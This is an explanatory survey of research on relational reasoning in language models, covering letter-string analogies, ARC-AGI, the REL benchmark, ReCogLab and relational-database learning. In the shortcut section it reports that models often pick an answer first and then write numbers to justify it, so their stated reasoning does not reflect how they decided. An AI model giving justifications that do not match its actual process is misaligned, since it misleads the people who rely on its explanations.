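In the matching problem, x y l changes to x y k, and the solver must change t n j in the same way. In this alphabet k follows l and r follows j, so the answer is t n r. The relations are the same as before, with different letters. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet, where k comes just before l, would read the change as a step backwards and turn j into i.

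In a harder version, the last letter moves two places. If q a h v changes to q a h m, then k w b f changes to k w b t.

### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies it had not been trained on, at about the level of university students. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) describes their study, which covered letter strings, analogies between words, analogies between stories, and grids of digits modelled on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. The letter strings involved six changes: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter and sorting. Some problems also had up to three complications, such as numbers in place of letters or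 a reversed order. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter problem.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned them in training. They gave GPT-3 and 121 students problems that used the shuffled alphabet and moved letters by two places. The students' accuracy stayed high, although Webb had expected people to find such problems much harder too. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of change. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and sorting, neither of which requires supplying a letter that isn't in the string.

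Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet by degrees. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three models. Accuracy across all the alphabets was:

| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
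| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3's score on problems with one complication excludes those that use symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar alphabets and worst with symbols. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With three complications, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet, so the evidence that people are more robust comes mainly from the easier problems.

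Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Using a shuffled alphabet requires working out the positions of letters in a list, and language models were known to count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, but did not suggest that it do so. Given the problem with q a h v, it wrote a program that found v at position 15 and m at position 17. It inferred that the last letter moves two places and used the program to get from f to t.

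Using code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved two. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of about 200 people. Without code it did much worse. Results were nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 had not just memorised published answers. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed another rule that also fitted the example. For instance, x k l y w becomes x y l k w if you sort the letters into the invented alphabet's order, but also if you swap the second and fourth letters. Sorting h r q a j gives j r q a h, while swapping its second and fourth letters gives h a q r j.

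These results are good evidence that GPT-4 could find a relation in an alphabet it had never seen, but weaker evidence that trouble with counting had caused its earlier errors. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement may have come from this chain of thought. Moving a letter by one place also needs little counting, since it only requires finding the letter in the list and reading the next one. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually do this when asked directly.

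Counting also can't easily explain the results on the grids of digits. In the original test, the missing digit was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the new ones. GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy, so the unfamiliar layout seems to have caused the drop.

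The stories test Gentner's theory more directly, because the right and wrong answers have the same characters and events, but only the right one shares the original story's causal relations. In one original story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but cannot reach them. In the right answer, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to check, but cannot afford them. In the wrong answer, she wants the records, finds that she can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's original data, GPT-4 chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 11 when it came second. The order made no such difference to the people Lewis and Mitchell tested.

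The two sides were partly measuring different things, so both findings can be true. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise a relation in unfamiliar material if it had help with the other steps. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models of the time often failed to apply familiar relations to unfamiliar material when they had to answer immediately. Anyone who relies on a model's answers needs to know about this second finding.

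### Newer models on the same problems

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 problems each from Webb and colleagues' test:

| Model | Letters move one place | Letters move two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
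| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the harder version in Webb and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, got nearly everything right, and it reached 89.3% on the easier version even at its lowest reasoning setting. An unfamiliar alphabet is therefore no longer an obstacle for the best models. Long and colleagues do not state whether the models could run code, so the results don't show whether counting was the original problem. They also used a single shuffled alphabet, and problems built on such an alphabet have been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them.

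Correcting a wrong letter was the hardest task for several models. When letters were two places apart, Qwen solved 3% of these problems and GLM 7%. The task itself may partly explain the low scores, because GPT-4 with code had failed all ten such problems in Webb and colleagues' test, each time giving an answer that followed another valid rule.

Researchers also have some evidence about how models solve these problems internally. Llama's symbol-processing attention heads, described earlier, handled patterns of sameness. According to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a circuit with the same three stages operates on letter strings, where the relation is "next" or "previous". The two tasks share some of the most important heads but use different ones in the first stage. A model may therefore use a similar method for several relations while recognising each with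 different heads.

### More relations, with nonsense words

An alphabet has only one kind of relation, order. Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, tested many more. They wrote 1,364 problems and made ten versions of each, mostly by changing the nonsense words, for a total of 13,640. In a typical problem, COR is the same as WUG, WUG is different from LOM, and the model must say whether COR is the same as LOM. Other problems concerned opposites, more and less, before and after, parts and wholes, or viewpoint ("If here were there and there were here, would A be here?"). Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%.

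The researchers tested two Llama models and two of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models, GPT OSS 20B and 120B. All four were close to perfect on "more/less" and "before/after" problems, even with five facts to combine. Opposites were harder. If A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A is the same as C, so a solver has to track whether the number of opposites is odd or even. The Llama models scored 55% and 61% on these problems and fell to chance as the number of facts grew, while the reasoning models lost only about ten points. Because the prompt asked for only "yes" or "no", the reasoning models' advantage may come more from being able to reason before answering than from a better grasp of opposites.

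Some problems defined one nonsense word and asked the model to work out the meaning of another from the relations between them. For example, if AGU means "yes", BUR means the same as AGU and LOP is the opposite of BUR, does LOP mean "yes"? The reasoning models averaged 97% and 99% on this group, and the Llama models 69% and 82%. Shuffling the facts in all the problems changed most scores only slightly, although GPT OSS 120B lost about five points in most groups. A model that relied on related facts appearing next to each other would have done much worse.

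The models did worst on analogies. These problems gave two facts, such as "A is the same as B" and "B is the same as C", and asked whether the two pairs stood in the same relation. The reasoning models scored 83% and 84%, and both Llama models scored 55%. But on analogies about more and less, the Llama models scored below 25%, far worse than guessing, so they were consistently giving the answer marked wrong. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest a good reason. If A is five more than B, and B is twenty more than C, one can reasonably say that the two relations differ. We therefore can't conclude from the low scores that the models failed to compare the relations.

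The researchers did not test people on the same problems. In an earlier study with a much shorter version of the test, adults scored between 80% and 90% on most relations and about 65% on analogies. Because the test uses nonsense words, it also doesn't show how models treat familiar things, which they already associate with many others.

### When models know the numbers but use a shortcut

A model asked whether the Danube or the Nile is longer could recall both lengths and compare them, or it could name the more famous river. Gentner's distinction applies here too, because fame is a property of one river, while "longer than" is a relation between two. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models with 1 to 32 billion weights on ten such quantities, including the heights of mountains, the populations of cities and the hotness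 of peppers. They asked each model to compare two things and, separately, to give the number for each.

The numbers the models gave implied the right order more often than their direct answers did. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain many of their mistakes.

Lehmann and colleagues examined three shortcuts: which of the two things the question names first, which is more popular, and which is more closely associated with words like "longest". Shortcuts often agree with the truth, since Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain. The researchers therefore selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. They measured the effect of a cue as

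(accuracy when the cue favours the right answer) / (accuracy when it favours the wrong answer)

which is 1 if the cue has no effect. Order mattered most. For Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights the ratio was almost 2, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position it favoured. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association. For the model's own numbers, it rose to around 1.5 in the largest models. In the smallest models, a simple formula based on the three shortcuts predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did.

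Models with 32 billion weights also tended to follow their numbers when these were accurate or far apart and to rely on shortcuts otherwise, while the smallest models hardly made this distinction. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points in the Qwen3 models but did not remove the inconsistency, because the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. A written comparison therefore does not prove that the model used the numbers. The study included no frontier models, which may be more consistent.

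### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. In each one, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) gives examples of what this can require, such as extending a diagonal line from an object to a boundary, recognising a rotated shape or comparing quantities. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of these puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

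ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, lists these scores:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

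For comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. Models have been slower to improve on the games in ARC-AGI-3, where every leading model scored below 1% at release, according to R&D World. GPT-5.6 could find the rules of most grids but not of most games, so working out a rule from chosen examples and discovering one by acting are separate skills.

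Test conditions also greatly affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With this second setup and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

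Astra's notes are more direct evidence about relations than its score. They recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come first, in a compact notation that Astra invented while playing. But Astra did much better with its hidden reasoning preserved, so the notes probably leave out much of what it used.

High scores on these tests show that the best models can infer many unfamiliar rules from little evidence, including rules about how objects are arranged. But the tests also require a solver to pick out objects and count, and the games require exploration and planning, so the scores don't measure the use of relations alone. A model can also produce a correct grid using a rule that the designer did not intend. To check for this, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude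 Sonnet 4 to state the rule in words as well as draw the grid, and had people judge whether the rule was the intended one. The stated rules almost always matched the models' grids, whether the grids were right or wrong, so they are a useful guide to whether a model used the intended relation or another pattern that happened to fit.

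## The REL benchmark: how many things a model can relate at once

Most of the problems described so far depend on relations between two things, such as one letter following another, but many practical questions involve more. In John's (2026) example from *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks that AI…*, a doctor choosing a treatment has to weigh a patient's age, medical history, symptoms and past treatments together. REL, a benchmark from Harvard University and the Broad Institute, tests how accuracy changes as a model has to relate more things at once. Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues released it in April 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026).

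### Relational complexity

REL's central measure comes from psychology. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, defined the relational complexity of a task as the number of interacting variables a person must represent in parallel during its most demanding step. If someone's choice of restaurant depends only on money, the relation is binary, because it links two variables, the amount of money and the restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much difference money makes, the person has to consider three variables together. If hunger changes the effects of both money and the occasion, there are four.

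The same measure explains why "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is so hard to read. It has only nine words, but the reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once, because none of the verbs has a clear subject until the sentence ends.

Halford and colleagues estimated that adults can process about four variables in parallel. They relied mainly on studies of memory and visual scanning, most of which found a limit of three to five items. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students experienced in statistics how many interacting factors they could confidently interpret. Ten said two, fourteen said three and six said four. The outcome is also a variable, so three factors make four variables. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and Halford and colleagues call the limit soft.

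People can still handle more complicated problems by treating several variables as one or splitting a task into steps. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver reads it as one number on a dial. To add nine numbers, a person keeps a running total, and each step relates only the old total, the next number and the new total. The whole sum is a relation with ten roles (the nine numbers and their total), so its arity is ten, but its relational complexity is three. Halford and colleagues therefore define a task's complexity by the least demanding strategy available.

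Fesser and colleagues apply the measure to language models. They distinguish relational complexity from operand complexity, which is the difficulty of identifying or representing each item. Adding two 20-digit numbers has the same relational complexity as adding 2 and 3, but the longer numbers are harder to handle.

### Raven's matrices with numbers

Raven's matrices show a grid of shapes with one cell missing. In the simplest kind, the solver only has to find a shape identical to a given one, such as a solid upright triangle. The solver keeps one item in mind, so the complexity is 1. In another, a semicircle rotates from cell to cell, and the solver can work out the missing cell from the two visible cells in its row, so the complexity is 2. A harder matrix has a rule for rows and a rule for columns, and the missing cell must satisfy both. The solver has to combine two cells from the row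 with two from the column, so the complexity is 4.

REL replaces the shapes with numbers and offers eight answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. One of its grids is:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 723 | 38 | 761 |
| 152 | 204 | 356 |
| 233 | 279 | ? |

Since 723 + 38 = 761 and 152 + 204 = 356, the missing number is 233 + 279 = 512. In other grids, the rule subtracts some of the columns. If a row contains the numbers a₁ to aₙ, then

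aₙ = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙ₋₁aₙ₋₁

where each s is either +1 or −1 and stays the same for every row. REL gives this rule a complexity of n. There are four possible combinations of signs in a 3×3 grid and 256 in a 9×9 grid.

Other puzzles stack several grids into a three-dimensional block. In one example, the first layer has the rows 3 6 5, 4 8 9 and 1 7 9, and the missing number is at the bottom right of the second layer. The answer is 30. It is the sum of the number in the same place in the first layer, which is 9, and three of that number's neighbours: 7 to the left, 9 above and 5 below. (The layer wraps round, so the top row comes below the bottom row.)

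Fesser and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Their project page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, lists each model's average accuracy across all sizes:

| Rule | Complexity according to REL | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each number changes by a fixed step | 2 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
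| Each row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | 54.2% | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| The last number is a sum with hidden signs | n | 16.8% | 23.6% | 28.0% |
| Sum of four earlier numbers in a block | 4 | 74.2% | 71.6% | 79.2% |
| Sum of five earlier numbers in a block | 5 | 54.2% | 50.8% | 59.4% |
| Sum of neighbours in a block, modulo 7 | 6 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 10.6% |

On the two simplest rules, accuracy stayed above 90% even for 30×30 grids. When each row had the same numbers in a different order, Claude and Gemini did no better than guessing at that size. With hidden signs, only GPT-5.2 beat guessing on 9×9 grids, with 21% accuracy, and no model did on larger grids. Prompt length cannot explain these differences, because grids of the same size have the same number of cells under every rule.

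The difficulty of finding the rule might affect models' scores. REL's algebra prompts show the numbers and the possible answers but not the rule, so a model has to discover the rule before applying it. In a published example of the five-number rule, the relevant numbers add up to 31, but the matching option is 9 because the puzzle works modulo 11, using only the remainder after division by 11. The prompt does not mention this.

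Several results suggest that much of the difficulty was in finding the rule. Accuracy on the four-number rule rose from 56–64% on small blocks to 77–87% on large ones, which have the same complexity but provide more examples of the rule. In another test with five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 solved 91.2% of 9×9 grids with reordered rows, which have complexity 9, but only 24.8% of 3×3 grids with hidden signs, which have complexity 3. Once a solver knows the signs in a 3×3 grid, it only has to do a single calculation with two numbers.

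Fesser and colleagues also looked at Claude's reasoning about reordered rows. Claude often considered several possible rules, repeated itself and ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number. This is hard to reconcile with a limit on how many numbers it can bind.

Fesser and colleagues give the rule for neighbours a complexity of 6, but the procedure they describe for generating these puzzles adds only four neighbours in the same layer. All three models performed at chance on these puzzles, even though they solved most puzzles that used the other rule that sums four numbers.

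### Finding species that share a stretch of DNA

REL's main biology task concerns homoplasy, where distantly related species share a feature they did not inherit from a recent common ancestor. Fesser and colleagues generated family trees, usually of 50 species, and simulated the species' DNA sequences. They then inserted the same short stretch of DNA, called a motif, into 2 to 25 species that were far apart on the tree. A model received the sequences and the tree and had to say whether there was homoplasy and list the species involved. REL defines complexity here as the number of species with the motif.

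Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. To find out why, Fesser and colleagues fitted a regression for each model to estimate how much each factor contributed when the others stayed the same. The number of species uniquely accounted for 24% of the explainable variation for Claude, 32% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.2. The next most important factor was the motif's share of the sequence for Claude (7%), prompt length for Gemini (17%) and distance on the tree for GPT-5.2 (6%). So longer prompts do not explain most of the effect.

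The regression cannot separate complexity from the scoring, however, because an answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right species. With more species, there are more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a model has a fixed 77% chance of classifying each species with the motif correctly, independently of the others, and makes no other errors. Its accuracy for k species is then 0.77ᵏ:

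| Species with the motif | Average accuracy of the three models | 0.77ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 13% | 7% |
| 15 | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 1% | 0.1% |

The models' accuracy fell more slowly than this simple calculation predicts. The decline is therefore compatible with a model that handles each species equally well no matter how many there are. Gemini's errors fit this account, since it often found some of the species and missed others. Claude, by contrast, often identified relevant species early on but later concluded that there was no homoplasy. A score that gave credit for each species would help distinguish these failures from a limit on binding.

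Accuracy also did not fall steadily, rising from about 15% with two species to 35% with four, perhaps because a motif is easier to notice when more species share it. When the motif took up less than 5% of the sequence, and so was harder to notice, no model scored above 2.6%.

In another biology task, GPT-5.2 received a table of a protein's measured fitness under every combination of several mutations and had to choose the best explanation of how the mutations interact. Its accuracy was between 76% and 83% with two mutations but between 7% and 12% with six, where guessing would score 25%. The table grows from 4 to 64 rows, so complexity and input length rise together. The score well below chance suggests that the model consistently chose certain wrong explanations, and losing track of the mutations would not by itself cause that.

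### Comparing molecules

The chemistry tasks use SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. For example, ethanol is CCO and dimethyl ether is COC. These two molecules are constitutional isomers, which means that they contain the same atoms joined in different ways. The three main tasks and the models' average scores were:

| Task | Complexity according to REL | Average score |
|---|---|---|
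| Decide whether all the molecules in a list are isomers of each other | 2 | 65.7% |
| Find the largest structure that all the molecules share | 2 | 38.1% |
| List the isomers missing from an incomplete set | Grows with the set | 26.0% |

The first two tasks have the same relational complexity but different operand complexity, because finding a shared structure is harder than counting atoms. *Falsification logbook* notes that most of the fall in scores, 27.6 of 39.7 points, occurs between these two tasks. The logbook is a coding agent's check of the paper's figures, made for *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a Hugging Face project in which such agents try to reproduce the main claims of the conference's papers.

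The scores are also hard to compare because they measure different things. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no question about isomers, and GPT-5.2 scored 50.1%. The score on the third task is the percentage of missing isomers the model found, out of an average of 29.

Results within each task are more informative. On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy rose from 56% with 5 molecules to 71% with 50, so more items did not in themselves make the task harder. On the missing-isomer task, the score fell from 30.0% to 21.2% as the list of known isomers grew from 5 to 50. Both results fit the claim that complexity matters more than the number of items, although the second task also requires knowing which structures are chemically possible.

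### More thinking, examples and tools

After testing several ways to help models, Fesser and colleagues conclude that the number of things a model has to relate at once limits its performance, and that extra reasoning or examples do not remove this limit.

Raising the limit on reasoning from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens made little difference. Accuracy improved by about two or three points on two of the algebra rules and by 0.4 points on the chemistry tasks. According to *Falsification logbook*, the algebra gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). But even 16,384 tokens is a modest limit for a model that has to test hundreds of possible rules in writing, and the experiment doesn't show what a much larger limit would do.

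A worked example raised the chemistry scores by three to seven points. Fesser and colleagues did not try one with the algebra puzzles, where the rule is hidden and a worked example might have helped most. Stating the rule in the prompt would be a better control, because the model would only have to apply it.

Fesser and colleagues gave a model explicit steps for the DNA task: find groups of species with matching motifs, check which groups recur, check how far apart they are on the tree, and then answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with 4 species and from 5% to 10% with 20, but stayed at 5% with 25. They take the shrinking benefit as evidence of an intrinsic limit, but the scoring could produce the same pattern. An accuracy of 65% with 4 species corresponds to a chance of about 90% of getting each species right, which would give a 12% chance of getting all 20 right and a 7% chance of getting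 all 25 right.

Splitting a task into steps also raises a question about how REL counts complexity. REL gives the yes-or-no question about isomers a complexity of 2, because a model can go through the list and compare each molecule with the shared formula. A similar method works for grids with reordered rows. The solver can take one number at a time from a complete row and check whether it appears in the incomplete one, relating two things at each step. By this standard, these grids also have a complexity of 2 at any size, though larger grids take more steps and so offer more chances for error. Similarly, once the signs are known, the solver can keep the hidden-sign sums simple with a running total.

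A model that writes code can split tasks in this way very reliably. A short program can list every species with a given motif, or try all 256 combinations of signs for a 9×9 grid. For a 30×30 grid, the 29 complete rows give 29 linear equations for the 29 signs, which standard software solves almost instantly. The model would still have to find the right rule or method, but it would not have to process all the numbers at once.

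REL includes only one test with software. Fesser and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a chemistry toolkit, RDKit, for the task of finding missing isomers. The model found just 9.4% of them, and its score still fell as the list of known isomers grew. This shows that help with reading molecules is not enough. The test is weak evidence about code in general, because RDKit does not generate every possible isomer, which is the hard part of the task. The researchers used a different program, Surge, to do that when they built the benchmark. They also did not test GPT-5.4 without the toolkit, so the toolkit's effect is unknown.

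The controls therefore answer the objection that long prompts or large numbers of items cause the failures. They only partly answer the objections about token limits and splitting the task into steps, and they do not address the hidden rules. REL shows that leading models from around the end of 2025 failed at many problems with small inputs, but it does not establish that a limit on binding was the cause.

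Other evidence suggests that models can represent relations with several roles. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) compared models' internal states for true groups of three to six items with their states for the same words in scrambled groups. In models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, a measure of relational structure was higher for the true groups at every group size. This makes a sharp limit at three or four items less likely, though it does not show how reliably models use such groups.

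People may not do better on REL. John describes its tasks as relatively simple for humans, but Fesser and colleagues did not test people, and few could mentally solve a 30×30 grid with hidden signs. GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest model with published REL results, and those cover only chemistry. The scores on REL's grids are probably out of date, since newer models solve more than 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which also hide their rules. John reports that the researchers plan to use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback, to train models on tasks with many interacting factors.

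### ReCogLab and the order of the facts

An earlier benchmark, *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025), keeps the relations simple and varies how the prompt presents them. It generates questions about comparisons, social networks, syllogisms and family records. Each comparison or friendship links only two things. For example, a model might read that A is older than B and B is older than C, and then have to say whether A is older than C. Longer versions require more links, but no single fact involves many items.

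Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. In comparison problems, nearly all the models did better when the facts came in order, so that each sentence shared an item with the one before. Reverse order also worked better than random order. Shuffling the facts changes neither the relations nor the length of the text, but a model can no longer add one fact at a time as it reads and has to search for the next link. REL did not vary the order of the information in this way.

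ReCogLab also separates the effect of longer texts from the effect of larger problems. Accuracy fell much more steeply when Liu and colleagues added people to a social network than when they added the same amount of irrelevant text. In large networks, the models were reliable only when the two people in the question were at most about six links apart. When the connection was shorter than that, adding more people, up to 70, reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro only a little. A problem can therefore become harder because it needs more steps, even when each step relates only a few things.

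The models also relied partly on what they already knew. They did better with statements such as "whales are larger than minnows" than with the reverse, and some scored below chance on the reversed statements. When random strings replaced the names, accuracy was in between. A model that used only the stated relations would do equally well on all three versions.

These models are now old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy as problems grow. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested five models on questions about personal relations. Their average accuracy fell from 93.0% on questions of complexity 3 to 82.4% on questions of complexity 6, though this complexity is not Halford's measure. GPT-4.1 fell only from 98.1% to 92.8%, while Llama 3.3 fell from 88.4% to 68.8%.

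## Models built for relational databases

The models discussed so far learned about relations mostly from text. But companies, hospitals and governments keep much of their most valuable information in databases that record which customer placed which order or which patient had which test. In *Why Isn't Relational Learning Taking Over the World?*, Poole (2026) argues that the world consists of entities and relations, not words and pixels, and asks why AI that learns from such databases has not spread as widely as AI that learns from text and images.

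David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, puts much of the blame on the available data. Valuable databases are usually secret, and many others are public because nobody cares much about them. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on collections of triples such as FB15k, which comes from a free database of general facts and includes only entities and relations that appear in more than 100 triples. In Wikidata, a larger collection of the same kind, Poole roughly estimates that over 98% of entities are the subject of fewer than ten triples. Entities that represent a relation with several roles, such as a wedding, are among them, so FB15k leaves them out. One of its triples links the musician Noel Gallagher to "marriage", but no triple gives the person he married.

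Databases rarely record which statements are false. A shop records what each customer bought, not what they didn't buy, so a model trained only on true triples can get a perfect score by calling everything true. Researchers usually make false triples by swapping in random entities, but they choose how many to make, so little can be learned about the world from the model's probabilities. In most tests, the model therefore ranks possible answers instead. Poole thinks ranking is rarely sensible. One FB15k question is to name a football team that has a forward. Every team has one, so even someone who knew every team could not guess which answer would be marked correct. A ranking also doesn't show how sure the model is, which matters to anyone who has to make a decision.

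Poole complains that nobody can connect an airline's reservation system to a learning program and get a demand forecast. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 attempt this kind of forecast.

### What a single table loses

Most machine-learning methods for tables need one table with one row per case, while a database spreads its information over several. Suppose a shop has a table of customers, Ann and Bob, and a table of products, a lamp for €80 and a mug for €5. A third table, of orders, links them:

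| Order | Customer | Product | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Lamp | Late |
| 2 | Ann | Mug | On time |
| 3 | Bob | Lamp | On time |
| 4 | Bob | Mug | Late |

To predict which customers will leave, an analyst needs one row per customer. A common automatic method, deep feature synthesis, follows the links and summarises each column separately:

| Customer | Orders | Late deliveries | Average price | Highest price |
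|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | €42.50 | €80 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | €42.50 | €80 |

The two rows are now identical, although Ann's late delivery was an expensive lamp and Bob's was a cheap mug. The table shows that each customer had a late delivery and bought a lamp, but not whether the lamp was the late delivery. Adding word vectors loses the pairing of people and items in the same way.

Hudovernik, López and colleagues (2026), in *KumoRFM-2*, built a database around this pattern. Models that used column summaries did no better than chance, while the researchers' own model, KumoRFM-2, made no mistakes. The researchers designed the example to defeat column summaries, so it does not show how often the problem arises in practice. An analyst who suspects this problem can also add a column for late deliveries of products over €50, which would be 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, though thinking of the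 right column is the hard part.

### Passing messages along the links

A graph network keeps the links. It treats each row as a node, gives each node a vector, and updates the vectors in rounds. In a simple version, the new vector for a node v is

new hᵥ = f(W hᵥ + Σ Wᵣ hᵤ + b)

where the sum runs over every node u with a link to v, and r is the type of that link. In words, each node multiplies its own vector by a grid of learned weights, adds a weighted message from each neighbour and a learned constant b, and then applies a function f, which here replaces negative numbers with zero. Each type of link has its own weights, so a message from a product can have a different effect from a message from a customer.

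In the first round, each order receives a message from its product. With suitable weights, the network can then compute f(late + expensive − 1) for each order, where "late" and "expensive" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. This gives 1 for Ann's lamp and 0 for the other three orders. In the second round, the network adds up the results for each customer's orders, which gives 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. It can tell them apart because it combines price and lateness within each order before adding up the orders. Nobody has to think of the column, provided that training finds these weights.

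Adding up evidence causes its own problem, which Poole calls the "Achilles heel" of relational learning. Suppose a model predicts people's ages from the films they have watched. Adding up the evidence from a hundred similar films can make the model far too confident, while averaging it gives a hundred films no more weight than one. The right method depends on how much the films repeat the same evidence, which Poole says models never account for.

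A simple graph network also cannot detect some patterns. Suppose that six otherwise identical customers each have two friends among the others. They could form two separate triangles or one ring of six. Either way, each customer has two identical neighbours, so every customer gets the same vector in both cases, however many rounds the network runs. Huang, Tichelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *RelAgent* that an ordinary database query can find the triangles.

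### How a vector design can rule out a relation

Knowledge-graph embedding methods represent each entity as a vector and each relation as an operation on vectors. They aim to fill in missing triples, such as who supervised a particular scientist. TransE, the 2013 method whose makers also created FB15k, represents each relation as a fixed vector that is added to an entity's vector. A true triple should satisfy h + r = t, where h is the vector of the first entity (the head), r is the vector of the relation, and t is the vector of the second entity (the tail).

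This cannot work for a symmetric relation such as marriage. If Ann is married to Carl, both of these must hold:

h + r = t

t + r = h

Adding the two equations gives h + t + 2r = h + t, so r = 0. The first equation then becomes h = t, so Ann and Carl have the same vector and the model cannot tell them apart. In practice, training only brings h + r close to t, so the learned vectors are a compromise, but more data cannot remove the conflict.

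RotatE, from 2019, uses rotations instead. Each entity is a list of points in a plane, and a relation turns each point by a fixed angle. A half turn can represent a symmetric relation, since one half turn takes Ann to Carl and another returns to Ann, so the two can have different vectors. Turning the other way gives the inverse relation, so "child of" follows from "parent of" without separate training, unlike in many language models.

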